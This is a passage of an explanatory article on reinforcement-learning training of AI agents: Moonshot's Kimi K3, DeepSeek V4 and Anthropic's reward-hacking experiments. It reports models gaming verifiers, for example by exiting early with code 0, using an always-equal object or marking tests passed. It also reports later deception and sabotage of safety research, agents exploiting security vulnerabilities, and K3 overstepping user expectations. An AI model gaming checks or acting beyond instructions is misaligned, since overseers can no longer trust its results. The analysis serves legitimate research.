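Qwen and GPT-4.1 scored almost the same in the fixed workflow, but GPT-4.1 scored 20 points higher as an agent. So a model that writes good patches isn't necessarily good at choosing its own steps. Training on agent tasks is the obvious explanation, and it fits what Moonshot says about K2. This is still an inference, because the models also differ in size and pretraining, and Claude's agent scores come from Anthropic's own set-up.

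### Agent Swarm: training a model to delegate

An agent that takes one step at a time is slow on tasks with many independent parts. To find the founding years of 100 companies, for instance, it has to search for one company after another, and its context fills up. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduces Agent Swarm, in which one model, the orchestrator, can create subagents, give each a part of the task, and run them in parallel.

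Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The subagents were fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and Moonshot treated their answers like any other tool output, excluding their text from the loss. Training them all together would have made credit assignment difficult, because a wrong final answer could mean that the orchestrator divided the task badly or that one subagent misread a web page while the others did well. With the subagents frozen, only the orchestrator's decisions receive credit, but the subagents can't learn to work better with it. To save computing power, the team began with small subagents and switched to larger ones later.

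The reward has three terms:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because without it the model tended to do everything itself, a problem Moonshot calls serial collapse. The orchestrator could hack this reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the middle term rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the final result.

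Like the bonuses in *SpeechGym*, these two terms give different scores to attempts that all end in a wrong answer. Suppose $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 0.2$ and both bonuses are between 0 and 1. A failed attempt scores 0 if the orchestrator did everything alone, 0.2 if it delegated but its subagents finished nothing, and 0.4 if they finished every subtask. This gives the orchestrator a chance to discover tasks where delegation helps.

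Moonshot reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so that by the end delegating raises the reward only if it leads to better results within the limit on steps. The computer-use experiment by Fan and colleagues shows the risk of keeping a bonus constant, since their constant bonus for tool calls increased the number of calls but not the number of tasks solved. An orchestrator could also get the bonus for completed subtasks by assigning trivial ones that always succeed.

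The limit on steps also encourages useful delegation, because it counts only the slowest subagent in each round of work:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

Here $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in round $t$, usually one, and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number taken by subagent $i$. Suppose four subagents need 5, 10, 15 and 30 steps. The round counts as 31 steps, one from the orchestrator and 30 from the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator divides the same 60 steps evenly, the round counts as only 16. Adding subagents lowers the count only if they take work from the slowest one.

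Moonshot chose the training tasks with the same aim. Many required searching a large number of independent sources or following several lines of reasoning, and a single agent would struggle to finish them within its limits. The prompts never told the model to delegate. As with Kimi-Researcher, the developers instead picked tasks where the behaviour they wanted would help the model succeed.

On broad searches, Agent Swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent and raised the F1 score from 72.8% to 79.0%. F1 gives equal weight to the share of the right items that the agent found and the share of its items that were right. The higher score matters more than the speed, because running several searches at once is expected to save time. The 4.5 figure is a maximum, measured on the kind of task that suits delegation best, and it reflects waiting time rather than total computation.

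The comparison doesn't show how much the orchestrator learned, because a single agent can't delegate. A better baseline would be an orchestrator with the same tools but without this training. Moonshot's training curves show accuracy rising together with the use of parallel subagents, which suggests that the training helped. The increase in parallel work alone would be little evidence of that, since the orchestrator was at first rewarded for it.

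### Nine models and a token budget

K3 is much larger than its predecessors. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token, and a context window of a million tokens. Moonshot has followed it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which appears in *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a physics research benchmark from November.

After SFT, Moonshot used RL to train nine complete versions of the model, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort, according to the analysis *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. It then merged them into one model through on-policy distillation. Users can therefore choose how much reasoning the finished model does on a problem.

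The levels of effort come from a token budget for each problem. An attempt that exceeds the budget gets a reward of −1. Training begins with the largest budget, then lowers it step by step to produce the versions that use less effort. K2's training already cut off and penalised responses that exceeded a limit for their type of task, but the purpose was to keep answers short in general.

A penalty of −1 changes when it makes sense to stop. Assume that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and that the model could answer now with a 20% chance of being right. If it keeps working and finishes within the budget, that chance rises to 80%. With a probability $q$ of finishing in time, continuing has an expected reward of

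$$0.8q - (1 - q) = 1.8q - 1$$

This exceeds 0.2 only if $q$ is above two-thirds. If running out of tokens earned 0 instead of −1, continuing would be worthwhile whenever $q$ was above one-quarter. The penalty therefore trains the model to wrap up unless it is fairly likely to finish. It also makes a wild guess better than no answer, which seems undesirable because an agent should sometimes admit it doesn't know.

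### Changing harnesses and unfinished attempts

Like Kuaishou, Moonshot varied the harness during training. It built the harness from interchangeable parts, including tools, system prompts, context management, memory and subagents, and combined them differently for different groups of tasks. The same parts can reproduce products such as Claude Code, Codex and Moonshot's own Kimi Code.

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), provides limited evidence on whether this worked. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, K3 scored 67.5 in Kimi Code and 67.3 in the unrelated mini-SWE-agent, whereas KAT-Coder-V2's scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by nearly seven points between harnesses. The K3 comparison covers only one benchmark, and the model still depends on its harness in at least one way. K3 was trained with its earlier reasoning always in context, and Moonshot warns that its output quality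 may become highly unstable if a harness leaves that reasoning out or if K3 takes over a session that another model began.

Like INTELLECT-3's developers, Moonshot had to keep slow attempts from holding up the rest, which is harder with a context of a million tokens. Moonshot stops generating once a certain fraction of the attempts is complete, updates the model with those, and continues the unfinished ones in the next round. If the fraction were 80%, a batch of 1,000 attempts would leave 200 to continue later.

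K2's training already did this. The drawback is again that a single attempt can come from more than one version of the model. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot deals with this by limiting how much the model may change on each token. Moonshot could instead discard the slow attempts, but that would remove the long tasks that the developers wanted K3 to learn.

### Why agents need unusual sandboxes

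Pausing an agent's attempt at a task means saving both the model's text and the state of the computer it is using. The text is easy to save, but the computer has edited files, running programs and perhaps a half-finished installation, all of which must be unchanged when the agent continues. Ordinary cloud services often don't need to save this state, because they run short, independent jobs and can replace a machine with a fresh one.

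In K3's training, a sandbox could also spend up to about 98% of its lifetime waiting for the model to produce its next output. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern at Amazon, where sandboxes used to train coding agents with the company's own service waited for the model 74–91% of the time. In a sample of 198, sandboxes used on average about a tenth of the processing power and 2% of the memory reserved for them.

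An agent can also damage the machine it runs on. Containers, the usual kind of sandbox, share that machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. An agent that experiments with disks or system settings can crash the kernel, which stops every other attempt on the machine. *Kimi K3 Technical Report Clearly explained* reports that Moonshot's early use of containers led to crashes and deadlocks of this kind.

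Moonshot developed AgentENV with partners to run these sandboxes. Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Moonshot released it as open-source software in July 2026. Each sandbox is a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel. An agent can therefore start containers or other virtual machines inside it without putting other sandboxes at risk. During the training and evaluation of K3, AgentENV created 51,219,741 sandboxes from 1,505,678 images, or about 34 per image. No single machine can store that many images, so AgentENV loads each one when an attempt needs it and keeps recently used ones on the local disk, according to kvcache-ai's *AgentENV*.

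Three operations matter most for RL:

- **Pause** freezes a sandbox while its attempt waits for the next round of training. AgentENV saves the memory that has changed since the last checkpoint and releases the hardware, so a paused sandbox takes up no processing power or memory. Saving takes 133 milliseconds and resuming takes 49, which is short compared with the time a large model needs for a long stretch of reasoning.
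- **Fork** makes copies of a sandbox. A grader can run tests or open programs in a copy without changing the original.
- **Snapshot** saves the state so that an attempt can continue after its sandbox fails. Without it, a crash near the end could waste hours of work.

Other developers have chosen differently. Tencent uses gVisor, software that intercepts a program's requests to the kernel and handles most of them itself. gVisor (2026) argues that this is cheaper than microVMs because gVisor runs inside ordinary virtual machines, while microVMs need direct access to the hardware. Amazon stayed with containers, and Yan and colleagues say they don't claim to protect against a malicious neighbour. DeepSeek's platform, DSec, manages several kinds of sandbox, so a developer can run a short calculation in a lightweight sandbox and an unpredictable command-line job in a better isolated one.

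Judging by Amazon's figures, waiting sandboxes can waste fairly little money. Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost only 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs, the chips that run and train the model. Getting a sandbox for a new attempt took at most 0.9% of the time per training step, while running the tests took 8–11% with one test suite. Starting the grading sandboxes in advance didn't clearly speed up training. These runs trained a much smaller model than K3, so the shares may differ at Moonshot. Still, a system like AgentENV probably helps mainly by letting long attempts survive interruptions and by preventing one agent from crashing the work of others.

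Large training runs have to handle bursts of sandbox requests and clean up sandboxes that are no longer needed. Amazon's runs created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks. One group of runs created an average of 1.8 per second, but its requests peaked at 132 in a single second. In a stress test, requests still produced sandboxes after the training program had given up on them, and 5,904 of these sandboxes stayed alive until the test ended.

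The sandbox can change the reward. Yan and colleagues ran the official fixes for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified under different conditions, and 15 of them passed in some conditions and failed in others. Blocking internet access changed the result for 11. An agent that wrote one of those 11 fixes could get a reward of 1 or 0 depending on a network setting. For this reason, Amazon now checks every task in the actual training set-up before training begins.

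### How much of the progress came from training?

K3 is a strong agent. On SWE Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, it scored 42%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 39% and Claude Fable 5 at 35%. It trailed both on Toolathlon-Verified, scoring 73.2% to Sol's 74.9% and Fable's 77.9%. It is unclear how much the 51 million sandboxes contributed to these results, because nearly everything else about the model changed as well.

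Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens of text, then continued with about 15 trillion tokens of text and images to make K2.5. K3 has a new architecture, with more than two and a half times as many parameters as either and more than three times as many active for each token. *Kimi K3* credits changes in architecture, data and training methods with making pretraining roughly 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, meaning that K3's design needs about 40% as much compute to predict text equally well. Some of K3's improvement over K2 therefore preceded RL training.

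Results on Humanity's Last Exam also point to the underlying model as a source of improvement. Kimi-Researcher, which was trained with RL specifically to search, scored 26.9% in 2025. K3 scored 43.5% without tools and 56.0% with them. Tools therefore added 12.5 points, but even without them K3 scored 16.6 points higher than Kimi-Researcher did with search. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests may have used different questions and K3 ran at its highest effort level. RL also contributed to K3's reasoning, though not necessarily RL with tools.

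Moonshot also considers the size of the underlying model important. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, it argues that developers of open models have improved post-training quickly but kept their models at around a trillion parameters. If they only refine RL at that size, Moonshot expects them to get similar results to one another and fall further behind the best closed models. Moonshot has a commercial reason to say this because it sells its models on their size, but it has also invested heavily in RL, the method whose limits it describes.

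The cleanest comparison in the series comes from K2.5, though it doesn't involve agents. Moonshot trained the model with RL on image tasks and tested it on text-only questions before and after. Its scores rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test; from 84.3% to 86.4% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond; and from 56.7% to 58.9% on LongBench v2, which tests work with long documents. Because the starting model was the same, RL is a likely cause of the roughly two-point gain on each test.

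K2.5 needed demonstrations before RL could teach it to use tools on images, for example to measure an object by writing Python code. Text-only demonstrations were enough, and in early experiments, adding demonstrations with images made the results much worse. Moonshot attributes this to a shortage of good image demonstrations and to pretraining on text and images together, which had already linked the two, so the model could apply what it learned from text to images. If this is right, SFT mostly brought out an ability the model nearly had, and RL then made it reliable.

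To measure how much post-training contributed to K3's agent skills, Moonshot would have to apply each model's post-training to the other's base model and compare all four combinations. That would be very expensive at this size, and no published results include it. The three models show that a leading developer considers RL in realistic environments worth an enormous engineering effort, but not how much of K3's ability came from that effort.

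A fault that Moonshot AI calls "excessive proactiveness" may be better evidence of what K3's training did. When K3 runs into a small problem or an unclear request, it may make decisions that the user didn't expect. Moonshot attributes this to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks. That makes sense, because nobody is there to answer an agent's questions during such tasks, so it has a better chance of a reward if it presses on. Moonshot advises users who need strict limits on an agent to write them into its instructions.

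## DeepSeek V4: the same base model trained twice

The Chinese company DeepSeek has released something close to the four-way comparison of base models and training that is missing for K3. In April 2026 it published preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 in two sizes, Flash and Pro. It then replaced them with retrained versions, V4-Flash-0731 at the end of July and V4-Pro-0813 two weeks later. The retrained models are much better agents but have the same structure, so a new design can't explain the improvement.

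Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token. Pro has 1.6 trillion, with 49 billion active. DeepSeek pretrained Flash on 32 trillion tokens of text and Pro on 33 trillion.

### The April recipe

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes the first round of training. DeepSeek added agent data during mid-training to improve the models' coding, then trained separate specialists for fields such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each specialist went through SFT on examples from its field, then RL with GRPO. Like Moonshot, DeepSeek also trained specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, by changing the penalty for long outputs and the size of the context window.

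Tests or simple rules graded the work that a program can check. For the rest, DeepSeek used a generative reward model, which is a language model that reasons in writing about an attempt before scoring it. This replaced the traditional kind of reward model, like WebGPT's, which turns each answer into a single number. For example, if an agent writes a market report and the rubric requires a source for every figure, a conventional reward model might return 0.6 with no explanation, while a generative one can go through the figures, find two without a source, and lower the score for that reason.

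The same network serves as both agent and judge, and DeepSeek trains it with RL in both roles. DeepSeek says that a small, varied set of human annotations was enough because the judge can reason through new cases. DeepSeek publishes no comparison with a conventional reward model, so it's hard to tell how much better this works. As with Kimi K2's self-grading, the model risks reinforcing its own preferences, and DeepSeek gives few details about how it scored the judge's verdicts.

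DeepSeek's cluster can interrupt any job to make room for a more urgent one, so DeepSeek saves each token as the model writes it and resumes interrupted attempts from the last saved token. Restarting them from the beginning would fill the training data with short attempts and teach the model to be brief, because long attempts are more likely to be interrupted. If each 1,000 tokens had a 1% chance of interruption, 90% of 10,000-token attempts would finish without one, compared with 37% of 100,000-token attempts.

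### Ten teachers and one student

DeepSeek then had to combine the specialists. For the previous model, V3.2, it had used a round of RL on mixed tasks. For V4 it switched to on-policy distillation, which KAT-Coder-V2 and Kimi K3 also use. The student, which will become the finished model, makes its own attempts at tasks. At every point in an attempt, a specialist acting as teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to each possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards those. More than ten teachers took part. The loss is

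$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is teacher $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight that DeepSeek gives that teacher. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a single next token $y$ it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_E) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_E(y)}$$

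Suppose the student has just edited auth.ts and only two tokens are possible. One begins a test run and the other begins a final message to the user. The student gives the test run a probability of 0.2 and the message 0.8. The coding teacher, which has learned to check its work, gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The divergence is

$$0.2 \log\frac{0.2}{0.7} + 0.8 \log\frac{0.8}{0.3} \approx -0.25 + 0.78 = 0.53$$

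If the student's probability for each token moves to 0.5, the divergence falls to 0.09, and it reaches zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. A teacher with a weight of 0.5 would add half of each divergence to the loss.

This version is called the reverse KL divergence because it averages over the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. It is largest when the student gives substantial probability to something the teacher would almost never do. With two possible tokens, the divergence is 1.61 if the teacher gives one of them 99% probability and the student gives each 50%, but only 0.64 if those probabilities are swapped. A student can therefore settle on one of several approaches that its teacher rates as likely and incur only a modest penalty.

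DeepSeek wants the student to learn from whichever expert suits the task, and it sorts the training samples by teacher. A single matching specialist therefore probably gives feedback on each attempt, although the formula might suggest that every teacher gives feedback on every token.

Many developers use an estimate that takes less computation because it uses only the token the student wrote. In the example, the student would usually write the message and get a score of $\log(0.3/0.8) = -0.98$. One time in five it would start the tests and get $\log(0.7/0.2) = +1.25$. These scores average out to the right value, but individual scores vary widely, and DeepSeek says this often makes training unstable. DeepSeek instead computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Storing that many probabilities for every position would take far too much space, so it saves each teacher's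 last internal state and recalculates the probabilities when it needs them.

This kind of distillation avoids two of GRPO's weaknesses. The student gets a separate signal for every token, and it can learn from a group of attempts that all failed. Distillation also has an advantage over SFT, because the teacher gives feedback on situations the student reached through its own outputs. However, the method can't check whether the teacher's feedback is correct.

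*Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) shows that a stronger model isn't always a better teacher. In its experiments, small models learned mathematics from either a larger model in the same family or a model of their own size that had been trained with RL. The larger teachers had higher benchmark scores but improved the students little. The same-size teachers produced substantial gains, apparently because the students could use more of their feedback. DeepSeek trained its specialists from the base model with SFT and RL, so they resemble the same-size teachers in these experiments.

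The same experiments indicate that a weak student can copy the teacher's local habits and drift into incoherent text, where the teacher's advice is no longer useful. Hong and colleagues found that training the student first on the teacher's own outputs could prevent this, even when it barely improved the student's immediate accuracy. The collapse of the small Qwen models similarly suggests that a model learns from its own attempts only if they are good enough to start with.

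### The second training

TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4-Flash API into public beta* (2026) reports DeepSeek's statement that V4-Flash-0731 kept the preview's structure and size but had been retrained. DeepSeek's description of V4-Pro-0813, which the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces, lists scores for all four models. The benchmarks include command-line work, coding, cybersecurity and office workflows, and all scores are percentages:

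| Benchmark | Flash, April | Flash, July | Pro, April | Pro, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 61.8 | 82.7 | 72.1 | 87.9 |
| NL2Repo | 39.4 | 54.2 | 38.5 | 61.5 |
| CyberGym | 38.7 | 76.7 | 52.7 | 83.3 |
| DeepSWE | 7.3 | 54.4 | 12.8 | 62.7 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 49.7 | 70.3 | 55.9 | 74.1 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 15.8 | 25.2 | 16.5 | 25.7 |
| AutomationBench, public | 10.8 | 25.1 | 12.8 | 31.8 |
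| DSBench-FullStack (internal) | 37.0 | 68.7 | 41.8 | 71.1 |
| DSBench-Hard (internal) | 25.8 | 59.6 | 31.1 | 67.2 |

Flash gained between 9 and 47 points on each of these tests. The July version of Flash also beat the April version of Pro on all nine, although Pro has more than five times as many parameters.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) confirmed that the improvement was large. On its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations, the old Flash scored 40, the April Pro 44 and the new Flash 50. In head-to-head comparisons on professional work, Flash's Elo rating rose from 1189 to 1559, so the new version should win about nine in ten comparisons against the old one.

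Artificial Analysis also found that the new Flash wrote 12% fewer tokens across the whole index, so it didn't improve just by thinking for longer. Its scores increased less on tests that don't involve acting as an agent, rising 5 points on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and 1 point on the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

In DeepSeek's own results on HLE, tools raised Flash's score by 10.3 points in April (from 34.8% to 45.1%) and by 13.7 points in July. For Pro, the gain from tools rose from 10.5 points to 17.3. The retrained models are better at the exam itself, and they also get more out of the tools, though some of that extra gain could come from finding leaked answers.

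### A gain of 21 points or 17

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSeek reports a gain of 20.9 points for Flash, while Artificial Analysis measured 17. (Subtracting the 56.9% in DeepSeek's April report would give 25.8, but that score was for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark* describes the newer version as a refresh that fixed faulty environments and instructions. The April Flash scored about five points higher on it.)

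The two starting scores are nearly identical, at 61.8% and about 62%. For the new model, DeepSeek reported 82.7% and Artificial Analysis reported 79%, a difference of about three of the benchmark's 89 tasks.

The harness is a likely cause. According to Flash's model card on Hugging Face, DeepSeek tested the new model in a minimal mode of its own DeepSeek Harness, at the highest reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis apparently used Terminus 2. In a post reproduced by The Code, the firm announced that it was switching away from that harness when it adopted a later version of the benchmark.

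Terminus handles tool calls differently from most harnesses. According to Vals AI, which also tests models, Terminus 2 expects the model to reply in JSON, a structured text format, but doesn't enforce this and only sends a warning if the JSON is invalid or missing. DeepSeek notes that Terminus returns results to the model as if a user had typed them. V4 keeps all its reasoning in context for the whole session when it makes ordinary tool calls, but in ordinary conversation it discards its reasoning each time a new user message arrives. Since every terminal result in Terminus can look like a new user message, V4 may lose its earlier reasoning at each step and have to work out its plan again.

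If this explanation is right, Artificial Analysis tested the agent with a partial handicap, and DeepSeek tested it in its best conditions. But the April Flash reasoned in the same way and got the same score from both. Either the handicap only began to matter once the model became good at long tasks, or DeepSeek tested the old version in a less favourable harness than the new one. The model card describes the set-up for the new model only. I'd treat Artificial Analysis's 17-point gain as the safer estimate of what the training added, since the firm tested both versions, and attribute up to four more points to the fit between model and harness.

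### Training against size

Averaging the nine agent benchmarks gives a simple comparison:

| | April training | Summer training | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash (284 billion parameters) | 31.8 | 57.4 | +25.6 |
| Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) | 37.1 | 62.8 | +25.7 |
| Gain from size | +5.3 | +5.4 | |

The second training raised both models' scores by almost the same amount, so the larger model kept almost the same lead. Leaving out DeepSWE, where the April scores are suspiciously low, reduces the gain from training to about 23 points and hardly changes the larger model's lead. Leaving out DeepSeek's two internal tests has a similar effect.

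The result varies by benchmark. On NL2Repo, Pro was slightly behind Flash in April and seven points ahead in August. On Terminal-Bench, Pro failed 27% fewer tasks than Flash in April (27.9% against 38.2%) and 30% fewer in August (12.1% against 17.3%), so by this measure size mattered as much as before. Pro's lead did shrink from 10.3 points to 5.2, which might suggest that good training makes size less important, but both models had fewer failures left to eliminate by then.

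The gains from training and from size depend on how much DeepSeek changed each one, so the table doesn't show that training matters five times as much as size. Pro is 5.6 times as large as Flash, but nobody outside the company knows how much more intensive the second round of training was than the first. A larger increase in size would presumably have raised the scores more, and an excellent first round of training would have left less to improve. The table does show that the April scores were far below what these models could reach, so a weak agent score may reflect the training more than the base model.

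Size has a clearer effect on what a model knows. In April, at the highest reasoning effort, Pro correctly answered 57.9% of the factual questions in SimpleQA-Verified and Flash answered 34.1%. More training as an agent doesn't seem to close that kind of gap. On Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, the July Flash answered 37% of the questions correctly, the same as before. Among the remaining questions, the share it guessed wrongly instead of declining to answer fell by about 12 points, to a still very high 84%. An agent can look up many of the facts it lacks, but even on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the April Pro was ten points ahead of the April Flash.

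### What DeepSeek hasn't disclosed

"The same base model" is an inference. DeepSeek has said publicly that the structure is the same, but it could still have changed the weights at any stage of training. DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* attributes the improvement largely to a new round of fine-tuning. The model's unchanged factual knowledge fits this, because a new pretraining run would probably have altered it. Some extra mid-training on agent data is still possible, since that could make a model better at using a terminal without teaching it many facts.

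As of August 2026, DeepSeek had not explained how the new fine-tuning differed from the old or what data it used. It could have built more environments, run RL for longer, repaired faulty verifiers or improved the way it merged the specialists. Any of these might account for the gain, and other developers would learn something different from each. DeepSeek also had not said how much compute the new fine-tuning used. If it used as much as pretraining did, it can't be treated as a low-compute alternative to a larger model.

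The comparison also depends on which teachers DeepSeek used. In April, it built a distillation system that can handle teachers with trillions of parameters. If it used Pro-sized teachers for the July Flash, part of the apparent effect of training is really an effect of the teachers' size. The experiments by Hong and colleagues suggest that larger teachers don't always pass on much to the student, but their largest teacher had only 14 billion parameters. This is less of a concern for the Pro results, unless DeepSeek had an even larger model to use as a teacher. The July and August recipes may also have differed. DeepSeek had two more weeks to work on Pro, and any improvement in that time would appear in the table as a benefit of size.

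DeepSeek may also have tuned the training towards the benchmarks. It chose which benchmarks to report, and most of them are public. In its table, the August Pro almost ties with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (87.9% against 88.0%) and beats it on the public part of AutomationBench (31.8% against 29.1%). But Artificial Analysis scored the August Pro at 36 and Fable 5 at 50 on a later, harder version of its Intelligence Index, in which private tests make up 45% of the weight. Vals AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* ranks the model 27th out of 36 on the firm's own index.

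These rankings could mean that DeepSeek prepared its models for well-known tests. They could also mean that the models are strong agents with weaker general knowledge, because the newer index also tests knowledge and science. Test preparation can't explain everything, though, because the July Flash improved on every evaluation in Artificial Analysis's index, including CritPt, a physics test with private answers, where its score rose by 9 points to 17%.

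The next model, V4.1-Flash, won't settle these questions because it differs from V4 in several ways at once. DeepSeek (2026), which introduced it in September, credited its results to new pretraining methods and larger-scale RL, but it also has 552 billion parameters and a new architecture. According to TNW's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, the technical report describes reward hacking during training, with agents occasionally using newly published security vulnerabilities.

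### New ability or better odds

A common objection to results like these is that RL teaches a model nothing new and only makes it do reliably what it could already do occasionally. GRPO gives this view some support, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task at which it never succeeds.

Researchers test the objection by giving a model several tries. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that it solves on a single attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a task with a success rate of $p$ on each independent attempt,

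$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves each task in a benchmark 10% of the time has a pass@1 of 10% but a pass@32 of about 97%. After RL, it might solve half the tasks every time and the other half never, which would make both figures 50%. Training would then have increased pass@1 fivefold but reduced the range of tasks the model can solve at all. If pass@k rises along with pass@1 even when $k$ is large, the model has probably learned to solve tasks it couldn't solve before.

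Some results for tool-using agents look like gains in consistency. Training in Corecraft and training with calibrated turn rewards on the airline tasks both raised the number of tasks that a model solved on every try.

GRPO also raised pass@8 on BFCL for both of the Qwen3 models that Zhu and colleagues trained, which suggests that RL did more than make the models more reliable on tasks they could already solve within eight tries. But eight tries are too few to show that a model can't do a task. A model that solves a task 2% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 85% of cases. If training raises its success rate to 10%, its pass@8 rises from 15% to 57%, even though it could already solve the task occasionally.

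Distillation differs because the student has an outside source of knowledge. Hong and colleagues found that on-policy distillation, after enough preparation, raised pass@k on competition mathematics for values of $k$ up to 32. That is stronger evidence of a wider range than a rise at eight tries, though it comes from mathematics without tools. But the student can learn from its teacher what it could never have discovered alone, so the question becomes where the teacher's knowledge came from. DeepSeek's teachers are specialists trained from the same base model, so any knowledge they gained beyond it came from their SFT data or their RL.

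DeepSeek has published no pass@k scores that would show whether V4's second training added new abilities or made existing ones more reliable. Its most striking result, Flash's rise from 7.3% to 54.4% on DeepSWE, fits either view. If the April version had a 7.3% chance of solving each task, its pass@10 would have been 53%, and the second training mostly let it solve in one try what it could already solve in ten. If it solved 7.3% of the tasks every time and could never solve the others, its pass@10 would also have been 7.3%, and the training taught it to solve many new tasks. Anyone with the weights of both versions could find out by running the April version ten times on each task.

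The objection relies on a distinction that matters less for long chains of tool calls. In the simple model without recovery, an agent that gets 95% of its steps right will finish a 300-step task about once in five million attempts. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 74% of the time. The first agent was able to do every step, but no realistic number of attempts would have produced a finished task. GRPO couldn't have trained it on that task, but could have trained it on shorter tasks until each step was reliable enough for it to finish the long one.

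## Claude trained on hackable environments: what else the rewards teach

If a verifier is flawed, an outcome reward can reinforce reward hacking, such as o3's tampering with timing functions. Anthropic researchers have twice trained Claude models in environments with such flaws to find out what the models learn besides reward hacking.

### A program that passes by stopping early

Suppose a coding task asks for a program that finds the shortest route between two cities. The verifier runs the tests and checks only the exit code, the number a program returns when it stops. By convention, 0 means nothing went wrong. An agent can earn the reward by writing the route finder or a program that stops with code 0 before the first test runs.

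If one of eight attempts solves the problem, another passes by exiting early and six fail, GRPO gives both passing attempts an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then makes the reasoning that led to the early exit more likely, along with the reasoning that led to the correct program.

The hack then gains ground because it works every time. Let $h$ be the share of attempts that use it and $p$ the chance that an honest attempt passes. The overall pass rate is $q = h + (1-h)p$, and in a large group the average advantages are

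$$\bar A_{\text{hack}} = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}, \qquad \bar A_{\text{honest}} = \frac{p-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

If 10 of 100 attempts hack and 18 of the 90 honest ones pass, the hack gets +1.60 and an honest attempt gets −0.18 on average. Training still reinforces the 18 honest successes, but the 72 honest failures outweigh them. On an easy task, where 95% of honest attempts pass, the figures are only +0.22 and −0.02. Training therefore favours hacking most strongly on hard tasks. Consistent with this, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a result from a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman that models that don't hack the standard version of a task may hack a harder one.

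### The November 2025 experiment

GRPO can't reinforce a hack that the model never tries. So in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic made sure their model knew some hacks before training it with RL on real coding environments from Claude's production training. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute later repeated the experiment on open models. Their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describes both versions of the original experiment.

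In one version, the prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them. In the other, the team first trained the model on synthetic documents about the hacks, and the prompt didn't mention them. The hacks were the early exit, an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, and a change that makes the test software mark every test as passed.

Training on the documents alone did not make Anthropic's model misbehave more, which points to the RL as the cause. This was worth checking because Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that training on documents that only discuss reward hacking can make a model hack more or less.

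According to Rogero, who writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of AI, learning to hack drastically increased other bad behaviour, such as deception and sabotage of safety research. The coding environments had not rewarded any of this. Anthropic then tried RL from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. It removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, where an agent can do the most damage.

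A change to the prompt worked better. In inoculation prompting, the developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The environment remains hackable, and the model still hacks it and gets the reward. Rewarding hacks that the prompt forbids also reinforces disobedience. A model that has permission to hack is following instructions, so the reward gives it less reason to become disobedient elsewhere.

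That is the usual explanation, but Rogero says the reasons for the effect are poorly understood. Rogero also cites later work in which such remedies hid the misbehaviour until a particular context triggered it. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend the method as one defence among several.

### A weaker effect in open models

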